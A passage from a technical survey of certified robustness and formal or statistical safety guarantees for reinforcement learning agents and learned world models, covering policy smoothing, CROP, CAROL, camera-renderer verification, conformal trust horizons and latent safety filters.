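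To keep the 97% guarantee for 100 steps, σ would have to be ten times as large, and the agent would still have to succeed 99% of the time with that much noise.

High-dimensional observations make the problem worse. The Atari frames in these tests have 84 × 84 greyscale values. Changing every value by one brightness level out of 255 has an ℓ2 length of about 0.33, and doing this to 100 frames requires B = 3.3. An agent with a 99% success rate would need noise with σ = 1.4 to certify a success rate of even 50%, but pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

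The loss over time was clear in Pong, where the certificates worked for a single goal but were useless for the full game, which continues until one player has 21 goals. The bound allows for an environment in which one early perturbation ruins everything that follows, whereas in Pong each goal depends only slightly on the previous one. If an attacker needs a perturbation of size 0.5 to win one goal, winning 21 takes a total of 0.5 × √21, or about 2.3. The perturbation a real attacker needs therefore grows with the length of the game, but the amount of noise the agent can tolerate does not.

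### CROP: certifying single actions and total reward

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, offer certificates for both individual actions and total reward. They study agents that estimate a value for each possible action and choose the highest. For the action certificate, the agent averages these estimates over many noisy copies of its current input. If the averages lie between V_min and V_max, the best action stays the same within a radius of

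(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)),

where q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to between 0 and 1. With rescaled values of 0.8 and 0.6 and σ = 0.1, the radius is 0.029. A network's values have no natural limits, so Wu and colleagues estimate a range from sample states and clip the outputs to it.

If every action in an episode has a certified radius larger than the attacker's limit per step, the attack changes nothing, however long the episode. This argument fails if even one step is vulnerable. In a deterministic environment, a search can then follow every action the attack could cause from that step onward and record the lowest total reward. Two possible actions at each of 30 vulnerable steps give about a billion paths, though pruning reduces this number.

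Two other certificates add noise to the whole episode, as policy smoothing does. One takes the average reward under noise and subtracts an amount based on a Lipschitz constant. It is very loose. For the agent in the table above, it would certify 59% for one step and nothing from the seventh step on, where policy smoothing still certifies 84%. The other certifies a percentile. Under an attack of at most ε per step for H steps, the p-th percentile of the reward is at least as high as the percentile

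Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ)

without an attack. If ε√H equals σ, the median under attack is at least as high as the 16th percentile without one.

In CROP, only the proofs for the two whole-episode certificates treat the attack as a fixed sequence, although *ReCePS*, a later paper by Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), describes the whole method as covering only attackers who do not adapt. The action radius holds for any perturbation of the current input within the limit, however the attacker chooses it, and the search follows every action such a perturbation could cause. The percentile certificate uses the same formula as policy smoothing with B = ε√H, so the theorem of Kumar and colleagues extends it to adaptive attackers. Their theorem also implies a tighter version of the bound on the average.

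| Certificate | What it guarantees | Adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy smoothing | Success rate or average reward | Covered |
| CROP, single action | The same action for one input | Covered |
| CROP, search | Lowest total reward, deterministic environments only | Covered |
| CROP, average and percentile | Average or percentile of total reward | Covered only through the policy smoothing theorem |

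In a recurrent agent such as Dreamer, earlier perturbations may already have changed the latent state, so an action radius computed for the current image alone does not cover the combined effect of earlier and current perturbations.

Wu and colleagues certified agents from nine training methods on Pong, Freeway, CartPole and a driving task. Freeway agents tolerated noise of up to σ = 1.0, but almost all Pong agents needed σ between 0.01 and 0.03. The search gave useful guarantees on Pong only for small attacks. For some Freeway agents, the search's reward bound matched the reward measured under attack over a wide range of attack sizes, so the bound was exact. In Pong, the action radius rose and fell as the ball moved back and forth, which suggests that training could concentrate on the vulnerable moments.

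### Tighter reward bounds and training for certification

Mu and colleagues limit how much an attack can change the probability distribution of episodes, then use convex optimisation to find the lowest average reward within that limit. With 10,000 episodes and 99% confidence, they report higher guaranteed rewards than policy smoothing at larger attack budgets, especially on Freeway. The advantage shrinks as σ increases. On Cartpole, the calculation for each budget took 0.016 seconds instead of 0.039.

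In a game where the reward falls steadily as the first coordinate of the first observation rises, an attack reaches policy smoothing's bound at every possible score at once. A better worst-case analysis therefore cannot guarantee a higher average if it uses only the reward distribution, even when that distribution is known exactly. A tighter bound on sampling error can still improve the guarantee. For 10,000 successes in 10,000 episodes, one inequality that Kumar and colleagues use gives a lower bound of 98.4% on the success rate at 99% confidence, while a Clopper–Pearson bound gives 99.95%.

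ReCePS also covers attacks that change the agent's actions directly. The agent takes its worst action with a small probability at each step, and the certificate bounds the damage an attacker can do by changing a given number of actions. Mu and colleagues tested this on Cartpole, among other tasks.

Better training can also raise the guaranteed reward. Policy smoothing trains agents on noisy observations but does not directly maximise the certified budget. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, start from a simple lower bound on that budget. If the total reward always lies between 0 and 1, the average stays above a target ξ as long as

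B ≤ σ(Φ⁻¹(average without attack) − Φ⁻¹(ξ)).

With σ = 0.2, an average of 0.9 and a target of 0.75, this allows a budget of 0.12. The average reward depends on choosing good actions under noise, so CAMP adds a loss that widens the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions, up to a set margin.

Adding this loss to ordinary value learning made the network overestimate its future rewards, so Wang and colleagues train two networks. A reference network learns action values in the usual way from noisy observations, while the main network learns to imitate its choices and widen the gap. Wang and colleagues report up to twice the certified average reward of earlier training methods. CAMP works only for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions, not for continuous controls such as steering angles. The approximations in its loss cannot invalidate the final certificate, because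 policy smoothing still computes the certificate from new episodes.

### A guarantee on reward does not cover the prediction

Policy smoothing treats the agent and its environment as a single black box. The theorem allows the agent to have a memory and does not require the next state to depend only on the current one. The method should therefore apply to an agent that contains a world model, although Kumar and colleagues tested only agents without one. The certificate would cover the reward such an agent earns, but it would not show that the latent predictions are accurate, or even stable.

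The certified event can also be a safety condition, such as finishing an episode without a collision. This comes closer to guaranteeing a safe system, the last of the four guarantees described earlier, without establishing the first two. With B/σ = 0.5, an agent that avoids collisions in 99.99% of episodes would still avoid them in at least 99.93% under attack. But confirming the 99.99% at a confidence level of 95% takes about 30,000 episodes without a single collision, which few real robots could complete.

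A simulator can supply that many episodes, and the guarantee then holds for the simulator. If a learned world model generates them instead, the certificate covers only the reward the model predicts.

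## Set-based guarantees computed through a learned model

A verifier can extend a certificate from a learned model to the real environment by widening each predicted set of states to cover the model's largest possible error, then carrying the widened set into the next step. If the bound on that error is correct, the widened sets contain every state the real system can reach.

### CAROL: an allowance for model error at every step

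*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) applies this idea in CAROL, a method for training and certifying reinforcement learning agents. At each step, the attacker may change every number in the agent's observation by up to ε. The attack changes only the observation, so the true state still follows the environment's dynamics while the policy reacts to false readings.

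CAROL learns a dynamics model from the agent's experience and encloses the possible true states in a box. At each step of an episode, it does the following:

1. Widen the box by ε, so that it contains everything the attacker could make the agent observe.
2. Pass the widened box through the policy to get a box of actions.
3. Pass the original box and the box of actions through the learned model to get ranges for the next state and the reward.
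4. Widen the result by the model's error bound, ε_E.
5. Add the reward range to a running total.

The lower end of the total is a bound on the return under any allowed attack.

Yang and colleagues give an example with one state variable. The next state and the reward both equal s + a, plus random noise with mean zero, and the policy chooses a = s. Starting from s = 1, the agent earns 2 and then 4 on average, for a total of 6. If an attacker can shift each observation by up to ε = 0.5, the first action lies in [0.5, 1.5]. Averaged over the noise, the first reward and the next state then lie in [1.5, 2.5], the second observation and action in [1, 3], and the second reward in [2.5, 5.5], so the total is at least 4. This bound is exact, because an attacker who lowers both observations by 0.5 achieves it. If the model's prediction of the next state could be off by up to 0.1, the bound would fall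 to 3.8.

CAROL's certificate covers the worst attack but only the average outcome of chance events. CAROL draws a starting state and all the random noise for an episode, computes the lower bound for that draw, and averages the bounds over many draws. This requires noise that does not depend on the state or the action.

The same calculation guides training. CAROL alternates between improving the model and improving the policy, and the policy's loss is

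L_normal + λ(R_predicted − R_lower − Δ).

R_predicted is the model's ordinary predicted reward, R_lower is the worst-case bound, and Δ is the largest acceptable gap between them. The weight λ rises while the gap exceeds Δ and otherwise falls towards zero. Yang and colleagues compute this term over a single step with interval bound propagation, and use the tighter CROWN bounds for the final certificates. Each training step takes about twice as long as in MBPO, the model-based algorithm that CAROL extends.

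### What the probability covers

Let R̂ be the average lower bound from N draws, V the variance of the bound between draws, and T the number of steps. Yang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true expected return under the worst attack is at least

R̂ − √(V/(δN)) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)ᵀ) · C.

The first subtraction allows for sampling. With 25 draws and 95% confidence, it is about 0.9 standard deviations of the bound.

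The other subtraction accounts for the probability, δ_E per step, that the model's error exceeds ε_E. The experiments use δ_E = 0.1, so the factor multiplying C is 0.65 after 10 steps and 0.88 after 20. C also grows with the horizon. The certified returns that Yang and colleagues report are values of R̂, before either subtraction.

The formula for C also seems to give too small a value. The derivation assumes that a state error affects the next state only through the policy's action, so the error grows by a factor of L_E · L_π per step, where L_E and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the model and the policy. If the policy ignores its input, L_π is zero and the formula implies that errors never build up. But if the world follows s + a and the model predicts s + a + 0.1, the model is off by 1 after ten steps, whatever actions this policy takes. A factor of L_E(1 + L_π) would include the direct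 effect of a state error on the next state.

The theorem also requires a value of ε_E that applies to every state and action. In a later version of the paper, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the error over the whole space is impractical. They estimate it from episodes with random policies and use the value for a 90% probability. A trained agent visits different states from a random one, and an attack may push it into still others, so the measurements support the assumption behind the guarantee but do not prove it.

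### Certified returns on simulated robots

Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. They trained against perturbations of 0.05 or 0.075 but certified mainly at 1/255, 13 to 19 times smaller. A full episode has 1,000 steps, but even at 1/255, CAROL gave no good certified return for Ant once the horizon reached 10 steps, or for HalfCheetah once it reached 20.

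CAROL still certified higher returns per step than MBPO and two methods that limit the effect of an attack one step at a time, SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO. Setting ε_E, the allowance for model error, to zero raised the certified returns and extended the useful horizon for Walker2d, but the general pattern hardly changed. This suggests that loose bounds and the attacker's accumulating influence limited the horizon more than this allowance did.

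The next table shows average rewards over full episodes, with and without an attack that pushes the agent's action away from its normal choice. The attack uses the larger training radius, so the certificates at 1/255 do not cover it.

| Robot | MBPO, no attack / attack | SA-PPO, no attack / attack | CAROL, no attack / attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 / 2,874 | 3,424 / 3,214 | 3,290 / 3,201 |
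| Ant | 4,052 / 406 | 5,369 / 5,327 | 5,697 / 5,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,706 / 2,315 | 3,194 / 3,232 | 5,822 / 3,962 |
| Walker2d | 3,816 / 3,617 | 4,272 / 4,444 | 3,784 / 3,774 |

Yang and colleagues describe policy smoothing as assuming a weaker attacker, although both methods cover attackers who adapt during the episode. The main difference is that CAROL limits the perturbation at each step, while policy smoothing limits the total over the episode. Policy smoothing also does not require estimating ε_E, because it needs no model.

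CAROL works on physical quantities such as joint angles and velocities, which the simulator provides directly. Yang and colleagues did not apply it to latent states learned from images. In that setting, ε_E could be small even if the encoder had lost information, as with the constant encoder described earlier.

### Replacing the camera with a renderer

To prove that a controller that reads camera images is safe, a verifier needs the set of all images the camera could produce from a given set of states, and no formula describes that set for a real scene. In 2022, Sydney Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), an image generator whose inputs are the physical state and a few random numbers. Joining the generator to the controller gives one network that maps a state to an action. This network has only a few inputs, so a verifier can split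 their ranges into small cells.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, identified two reasons the resulting bounds were loose. The original method computed a range of actions for each cell and combined it with the range of states as if the two were independent, which can miss a controller's stabilising effect, as in the earlier one-dimensional example. It then enlarged the result to whole grid cells at every step, which added more error.

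Cai and colleagues bound the generator, the controller and the vehicle's motion together, and unroll several steps before returning to the grid. On a benchmark in which an aircraft taxis along a runway, the older method's final reachable set was 175% larger than theirs.

All these camera methods use known equations for the motion of the vehicle or robot. Two of the papers below call their renderer a world model, but it only draws the current state and does not predict the next one. Their proofs cover uncertainty about the physical state, and in some cases the lighting, but not an attacker who changes pixels at will.

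### A renderer without random inputs

The random inputs of a cGAN have no physical meaning, so it is unclear what range a verifier should cover, and a wide range makes the reachable sets grow quickly. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, train a decoder that produces exactly one image for each state. Its training loss penalises differences between the real and generated images, both in their pixels and in the controller's resulting action. From the same starting boxes, the decoder gave reachable sets 2 to 637 times smaller than those from a cGAN.

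At each of 20 steps, the verifier passes a box of states through the decoder to get a set of 96 × 96 greyscale images. It then passes this set through the controller to bound the action, and uses the equations of motion to bound the next state. The bounds come from auto_LiRPA, a library for linear relaxation.

The set of starting states is too large for one proof, so the verifier has to split it. The best variable to split is not always visible in the image. In CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole, a single image does not show the cart's speed, so the speed has no effect on the first action. But it changes where the cart appears in later images. Action-guided splitting uses simulated runs to find the variables that make the controller's actions diverge over time. It left 8% of the starting set unsettled, compared with 86% for a rule based only on the current action, which never split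 the cart's speed.

The table shows the share of the starting set that each method settled within 400 seconds for two state variables or 800 seconds for four.

| Task | State variables | IBP, uniform splitting | Linear relaxation, uniform splitting | Linear relaxation, action-guided splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | 72.5% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 0% | 77.3% | 95.7% |
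| CartPole | 4 | 0% | 72.5% | 91.8% |
| Emergency braking | 4 | 10.9% | 12.8% | 44.5% |

IBP checked roughly eight to nine times as many boxes in the same time, but this did not make up for its looser bounds. Geng and colleagues attributed an average of 67% to 78% of the remaining looseness, depending on the task, to the decoder and controller, and the rest to the equations of motion. The two networks' share was smallest for small boxes, where the image barely changes.

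### A renderer with lighting as an input

A decoder that produces one image per state cannot represent changes in the weather or the light. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, add inputs with a physical meaning. In their main test, the extra input is the sun's altitude, from 0° to 90°, which adjusts the brightness and contrast of each colour channel. The state determines where objects appear.

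The test case is an emergency braking system that must stop a car before it reaches an obstacle. The state consists of distance and speed, and the camera image has 32 × 32 pixels. At every step, one network estimates the distance from the image, and another chooses how hard to brake. The proof must cover up to 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds, from each of 10,000 cells spanning distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second.

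The procedure first runs simulations, which quickly reveal most of the unsafe cells. For the rest, it computes bounds forwards in time, splits cells where necessary, and bounds several steps jointly. Finally, it works backwards from a collision to enclose all the states that could still lead to one. If the forward set at some intermediate step lies entirely outside this region, the car is safe from then on.

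| Renderer | Verification method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Unsettled cells | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN, greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| cGAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The procedure settled every cell with the greyscale cGAN and 81.8% with the colour world model. Nearly all of the unsettled cells in the colour test were ones it had not yet analysed. Backward analysis completed 58% of the safety proofs in the greyscale test and 90% in the colour test.

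Most of the failures are unavoidable. With full braking, the car slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, which is not enough to stop in time from about 32% of the starting states.

The verifier allows the sun to take a different altitude at every step, though the real sun barely moves in 12 seconds. This keeps the proof sound but makes it harder. The colour test uses a convolutional network to estimate distance instead of the attention network in the original benchmark. In a separate comparison with a limit of 10 GPU-hours, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and only 10 with an attention network of the original size, although the attention network's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate.

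### Exact geometry for simple scenes

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) avoids a learned renderer by treating the image as a background with a few moving parts. In Acrobot, for example, the first of two linked arms rotates around a fixed point, and the second rotates around the moving end of the first.

An existing tool, DeepG, bounds every pixel of each part above and below by linear functions of the part's angle and position. The parts also have masks, which give the share of each pixel that a part covers. With one part, the final pixel value is

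mask × part + (1 − mask) × background.

For example, if a black arm covers between 20% and 60% of a pixel on a white background, the pixel's brightness lies between 0.4 and 0.8. A modified version of CROWN propagates the linear pixel bounds through the blending and the controller. The equations of motion then give a box for the next state.

Estornell and colleagues tested controllers for Pendulum, CartPole and Acrobot, which have two to four state variables, using colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. Bounding the largest images took 4 seconds for Pendulum, 17 for CartPole and 26 for Acrobot. The reachable sets were useful several steps ahead, though they loosened over time, especially for Acrobot's second arm. Estornell and colleagues do not report what share of starting states they could prove safe.

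### From the rendered image to the real camera

A proof about a renderer would carry over to the real camera if the controller's behaviour were also certified within some radius of each rendered image, and the matching real image always lay within that radius. Current renderers are far from accurate enough. On test images, the colour world model of Akinwande and colleagues has a root-mean-square error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 30 brightness levels per colour value. Over all 3,072 values in an image, that is an ℓ2 distance of about 6.5. CIFAR-10 images have the same number of values, and none of the smoothing methods compared earlier certified 40% of those images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.

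The large pixel error might have little effect on the controller, so another approach bounds the difference between the resulting trajectories. In one version of their paper, Geng and colleagues run the system with the real camera and with the decoder from the same random starting states, and record the largest gap between the two runs. They then use conformal prediction, which turns errors on past runs into a bound for future ones, to find a gap that a new run will exceed with probability at most 5%, and widen the final reachable set by that amount.

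This allowance reduced the share of successful starting cells that could be certified from 96% to 94% in MountainCar, from 93% to 65% in Pendulum, and from 85% to 13% in CartPole. The CartPole allowance is 0.093 in every state variable, or about 5.3° for the pole's angle. The pole must end within 12° of upright, so the decoder's reachable set has to stay within 6.7°.

The 5% also applies to random starting states, not to each cell separately. If all 3,600 cells in the CartPole test are equally likely, every run from 180 of them could exceed the bound and the guarantee would still hold. Geng and colleagues widen only the final set, so their calculation is suited to checking whether the system reaches a goal at the end, but not whether it avoids an obstacle along the way.

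The version with action-guided splitting omits this step, and its certificates hold only for the system with the decoder. Geng and colleagues leave the transfer to the real camera for future work. Cai and colleagues likewise state that safety with the cGAN does not guarantee safety in the real world. Estornell and colleagues have no learned image error to bound, because their proof applies to scenes made of the specified parts, but they would still need to show that a real camera image matches such a scene.

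Akinwande and colleagues report that no formal guarantee relates their renderer to the camera, and they do not claim that their bounds account for floating-point error. Their tests use a driving simulator in place of a real camera. They plan to train on real camera images, which would show how well the renderer works outside simulation but would still measure its error only on the images collected.

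## Statistical bounds on how long a latent rollout can be trusted

A learned model's error can rarely be bounded at every state, but recorded data can supply a bound that holds for most new cases. Conformal prediction is the standard way to get such a bound, and it makes no assumption about the model or the distribution of its errors. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use it to bound how far a latent rollout can drift from reality.

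### How past errors become a bound

Suppose an engineer measures a dynamics model's prediction error on 99 recorded transitions not used in training, ranks the errors from smallest to largest, and takes the 95th as the bound. If a new error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions below, between or above the old ones. In 95 of those positions it is no larger than the bound, so the bound holds with probability 95%.

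With n errors and a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the error at rank

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

If this rank is larger than n, there are too few errors to give a finite bound. For α = 0.001, the engineer needs at least 999 errors.

The argument requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The 95% is an average over calibration sets. About one in 20 sets of 99 errors gives a bound that covers less than 91% of new cases.

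*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) applies the method to the gap between a robot's planned and actual trajectories, then uses that gap as a safety margin in planning. Errors within a trajectory depend on each other, so it helps to treat the whole trajectory as a single case. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) does this by giving each rollout one score that covers all its time steps. Calibration then requires complete rollouts with known true states.

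### Why attackers and planners break the assumption

Suppose a model's error is at most 0.1 in 98% of the states that occur in normal use, and 10 in the other 2%. With plenty of data, the 95% bound is valid and at most 0.1. But an attacker who can push the agent into the other 2% causes an error of 10 every time, so the errors no longer come from the distribution used to compute the bound.

A planner can have a similar effect without any attacker. It compares many action sequences and carries out the one with the best predicted outcome. Some sequences look good only because the model is wrong about them. If each of 100 candidates has an independent 5% chance that its prediction error exceeds the bound, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one does. If the planner tends to pick such candidates, the error of its chosen sequence will exceed the bound far more than 5% of the time.

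The size of this effect in practice is unclear. In Younger's experiments, every planner overestimated its return, by about 2 for 10-step plans and 2.5 for 30-step plans. Younger had expected this because the value function was trained to be optimistic. The experiments gave no evidence that a gradient-based planner exploited model errors more than random sampling did.

Calibrating on runs of the same planner helps, but adding the new bound to the planner changes its plans and therefore the errors that occur.

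### Pixels to Proofs: a tube around the plan

*Pixels to Proofs* uses conformal bounds to plan robot movements from camera images. In its safety tests, an encoder compresses each image to 5 or 12 numbers. The latent state combines these numbers with their change since the previous image, so it reflects speed as well as position. A small network, trained on five-step rollouts, predicts the next latent state.

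The prediction error e is the difference between the encoded next state and the predicted one. Its score is

eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e,

where the matrix Σ describes the directions in which errors are usually large. The conformal bound q on this score defines an ellipsoid of allowed errors. To keep the total failure probability of a T-step plan below δ, each step gets δ/T.

The planner chooses a sequence of actions and a feedback rule that corrects deviations from the plan. It uses a linear approximation of the model around the plan to compute how an error at one step would affect every later state. Adding up these effects gives a tube, a set of possible states around the plan at each step. The tube stays narrow if feedback shrinks existing deviations and keeps widening if they grow.

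A separate classifier predicts whether a latent state represents a constraint violation, such as contact with an obstacle. Conformal calibration also sets this classifier's threshold. The planner keeps the whole tube on the safe side of the threshold and inside the region that contains most of the calibration data.

The main theorem guarantees that the latent state stays in the tube for all T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. It assumes that the errors at each step are exchangeable with the calibration errors, and that the controller works for the linear approximation. It does not account for the difference between this approximation and the full model. The theorem covers only the tube, so a safety guarantee would have to add the classifier's probability of failure.

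The theorem requires calibration on held-out data, but the experiments used the same expert runs that trained the model. Models usually make smaller errors on their training data, so the bounds may be too small. For the rope task, the permitted failure probability was 0.4. If this applies to a whole plan, the bounds are guaranteed to hold with a probability of only 60%. If it applies to each of the ten steps, the failure probabilities add up to more than 100% and there is no guarantee. The theorem also covers only a single plan of 5 or 10 steps, whereas the robot replans at every step of a much longer task.

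The measured results are much better than these guarantees. The table shows the share of simulated runs without a constraint violation.

| Task | Full method | Same constraints, no tube | Latent safety filter | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm avoiding certain joint angles | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Moving a cube below a height limit | 94.3% | 30.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving a rope over an obstacle | 100% | 69.4% | 37.1% | 54.3% |

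The tube made a large difference on the cube and rope tasks, but each test had 35 starting positions and goals. Even if all 35 runs were safe, the failure rate could still be as high as 8.2% at 95% confidence. The test on real robot arms used the planner without the tube.

### How the horizon depends on model error

Instead of bounding the error over a fixed number of steps, one can ask how many steps pass before the error becomes too large. Suppose a small error ε grows by an average factor of exp(λ) per step. After T steps it is about ε · exp(λT). Setting this equal to a tolerance τ and solving for T gives

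T ≈ ln(τ/ε)/λ.

The rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent. The factor exp(λ) replaces L in the earlier L^k bound, but it describes average growth instead of worst-case growth.

With an initial error of 0.001, a tolerance of 1 and λ = 0.5, the horizon is ln(1000)/0.5, or about 14 steps. Reducing the error tenfold adds only ln(10)/0.5, or about 4.6 steps. Halving λ doubles the horizon to about 28 steps. These calculations include only the initial error. If the model adds a new error of 0.001 at every step, the total stays within the tolerance for only 12 steps.

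*Certified World Models* (2026) examines when this law applies to learned models. For a chaotic system, a standard theorem establishes the long-run growth rate of small errors, but it does not guarantee that a learned model has the same rate. In tests on the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables, three trained networks had exponents of 0.895, 0.919 and 0.977, close to the true value of 0.906. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, λ was close to zero and the local growth rate explained almost none of the variation in rollout errors (R² = 0.02).

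The paper also proves a bound that does not rely on an average. Suppose that, measured with a suitable notion of distance, the model never stretches a small difference by more than a factor Λ per step. The horizon is then at least

(ln(τ/ε) − ½ ln κ)/ln Λ,

rounded down, where κ measures how far that notion of distance departs from the ordinary one. With ln Λ = 0.5 and κ = 100, the earlier example gets 9 steps. This comes closer to a worst-case certificate because it covers a small change in any direction. But it uses a linear approximation, and it limits how far the model's own rollouts can separate, not how far they can drift from the real world.

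### An audit of trust horizons, and the role of symmetry

*Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026) combines an estimated growth rate with conformal calibration. It predicts a curve of error against horizon, then multiplies the curve by a factor chosen to keep the certified horizon from exceeding the measured one. The factor was 1 because the original curve was already conservative.

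In 50 audits, no certified horizon was longer than the measured one, and the median certified horizon was 67% as long. The violation rate could still be as high as 5.8%, because at that rate 50 independent audits would all pass 5% of the time. The smallest group had only eight audits, so by the same calculation its violation rate could be as high as 31.2%.

Across ten models, there was no detectable link between the certified horizon and how far ahead a planner should look for the best performance. The first trained model performed best near its certified horizon of three to four steps, but three of the ten failed at every horizon.

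Both papers focus on equivariant models, whose predictions respect a symmetry such as rotation. If a scene turns by some angle, the model's latent prediction changes by a matching transformation ρ. If the environment has exactly the same symmetry and ρ preserves distances, then

‖ρẑ_T − ρz_T‖ = ‖ẑ_T − z_T‖,

where ẑ_T is the predicted state and z_T the true one. The error is the same at every angle, so a horizon calibrated at one angle holds for all of them. Symmetry makes the errors equal, but it does not make them small.

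An approximate symmetry gives a much weaker guarantee, because any departure from it also grows exponentially. If λ = 0.5, a departure of 0.0001, about the size measured in one model trained on rotated examples, reaches a tolerance of 1 after 18 steps.

In a 3D test, the audit calibrated models in one of eight directions and checked the certificates in the other seven. Three equivariant models had no violations. One of two ordinary models had violations in 40% of checks, which fell to 11% with four calibration directions. The other had none, but its certified horizons were shorter. In a simpler 2D test, ordinary models did as well as equivariant ones. Gravity also limits the symmetry in practice, since objects on a table behave the same way only when rotated about a vertical axis.

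### Latent safety filters

A latent safety filter checks each action that a planner proposes and replaces it with a safer one if necessary. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a common version based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for finding the states from which failure is unavoidable. Each latent state has a value

V(z) = min{ l(z), maxₐ V(z′) },

where l(z) is the current safety margin and z′ is the state that follows action a. V is therefore the lowest margin the agent will meet if it acts as safely as possible, and a negative value means that it cannot avoid failure.

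This would be a guarantee if the model and the solution were exact. In practice, l comes from a classifier trained on labelled failures, and V is an estimate from reinforcement learning inside the world model, so neither has a proven error bound. In the *Pixels to Proofs* comparison, such a filter was safe in every run of the joint-angle task but did worse than no constraints on the rope task. The developers of the competing method built the filter used in that comparison, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

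The world model can also make wrong predictions with high confidence in unfamiliar situations. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025) treats high model uncertainty as a sign of possible danger and sets the uncertainty threshold by conformal prediction.

### Learned barrier functions and hidden information

A barrier function φ is positive in states considered safe. The controller must satisfy

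dφ/dt ≥ −αφ,

where α is now a positive rate. As φ approaches zero, it may fall only more and more slowly, so it never becomes negative. In latent space, this protects the real system only if the latent state contains enough information about safety.

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives the example of a cart balancing a pole on a track, where the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and rotation speed. Two runs have identical latent states and actions throughout, but in one the cart leaves the track after 1.8 seconds, and in the other it leaves at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds. No filter that sees only latent states and actions can tell the two runs apart, even if the latent model is perfectly accurate.

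If the missing information has a limited effect on safety, a latent barrier can still help. Mootz and colleagues prove that the true safety margin then never falls below

−(Lγ/α + D),

where γ is the largest error in the latent model's predicted rate of change and L is the barrier's steepest slope. D is the largest amount by which a state's true safety can fall below that of a reference state with the same latent vector. A designer can build this allowance into the barrier to keep the margin positive.

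The theorem needs limits on γ and D that hold over all reachable states, but the experiments used sample estimates of both. Training encoders to preserve the cart's position reduced the median estimate of D from 0.803 to 0.032. The estimated allowance then left a safe region for 29 of 30 encoders, compared with none of 29 without this training. These results help compare encoders but, as the paper states, do not certify any of them.

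### A calibrated filter in a maze

A conformal threshold does not require estimating γ and D. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, collected 598 unsafe actions and ranked them by a classifier's danger score. They set the threshold at the 11th lowest score, so the filter accepts a new unsafe action of the same kind with probability at most 2%.

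When the filter rejects an action, the system brakes. If braking keeps it in a recoverable state, Mootz and colleagues prove that one filtered action leads to an unrecoverable state with probability at most 2%. The proof covers only one action, and over an episode of 60 actions the permitted failure probabilities could add up to 120%. The calibration actions were random, and the researchers leave actions chosen by a planner to future work.

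The table shows the results for a planner that steered a ball through a maze with a randomly placed block. The share of goals reached excludes episodes in which the block cut off the goal.

| Filter reads | Safe test actions refused | Goals reached | Episodes ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 72% | 48% |
| World model's latent state | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| Separate encoder trained on safety labels | 16% | 72% | 7% |

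Both filters prevented most collisions, but the one that used the world model's latent state often stopped the ball before it reached its goal. That latent state did not encode the block's position, even though the block was visible in the images.

### How these guarantees differ from worst-case certificates

Under a conformal guarantee, a bound will hold for most new cases that resemble the calibration data, but it may fail for any particular one. The guarantee does not cover a perturbation set, unlike a worst-case certificate, which covers every allowed change to one particular input.

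A filter can meet its average error limit and still fail much more often on one type of hazard. In the maze, the filter that used the world model's latent state accepted 1.8% of all unsafe test actions, within its 2% limit, but 15.3% of those that were unsafe because of the block. Someone who could choose where to put the block could therefore make the filter accept unsafe actions much more than 2% of the time, without altering any pixels.

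Randomised smoothing could add protection against altered images, as it did for the quick test of Zargarbashi and colleagues. The filter would judge noisy images and use a stricter threshold. For an ℓ2 perturbation of up to half the noise level σ, keeping the 2% limit under attack would require accepting at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.02) − 0.5) ≈ 0.5%

of unsafe actions without an attack. None of the latent safety papers above tests this. At a 0.5% limit, the filter with the separate encoder already refuses 25% of safe actions instead of 16%, before any noise makes the images harder to read.
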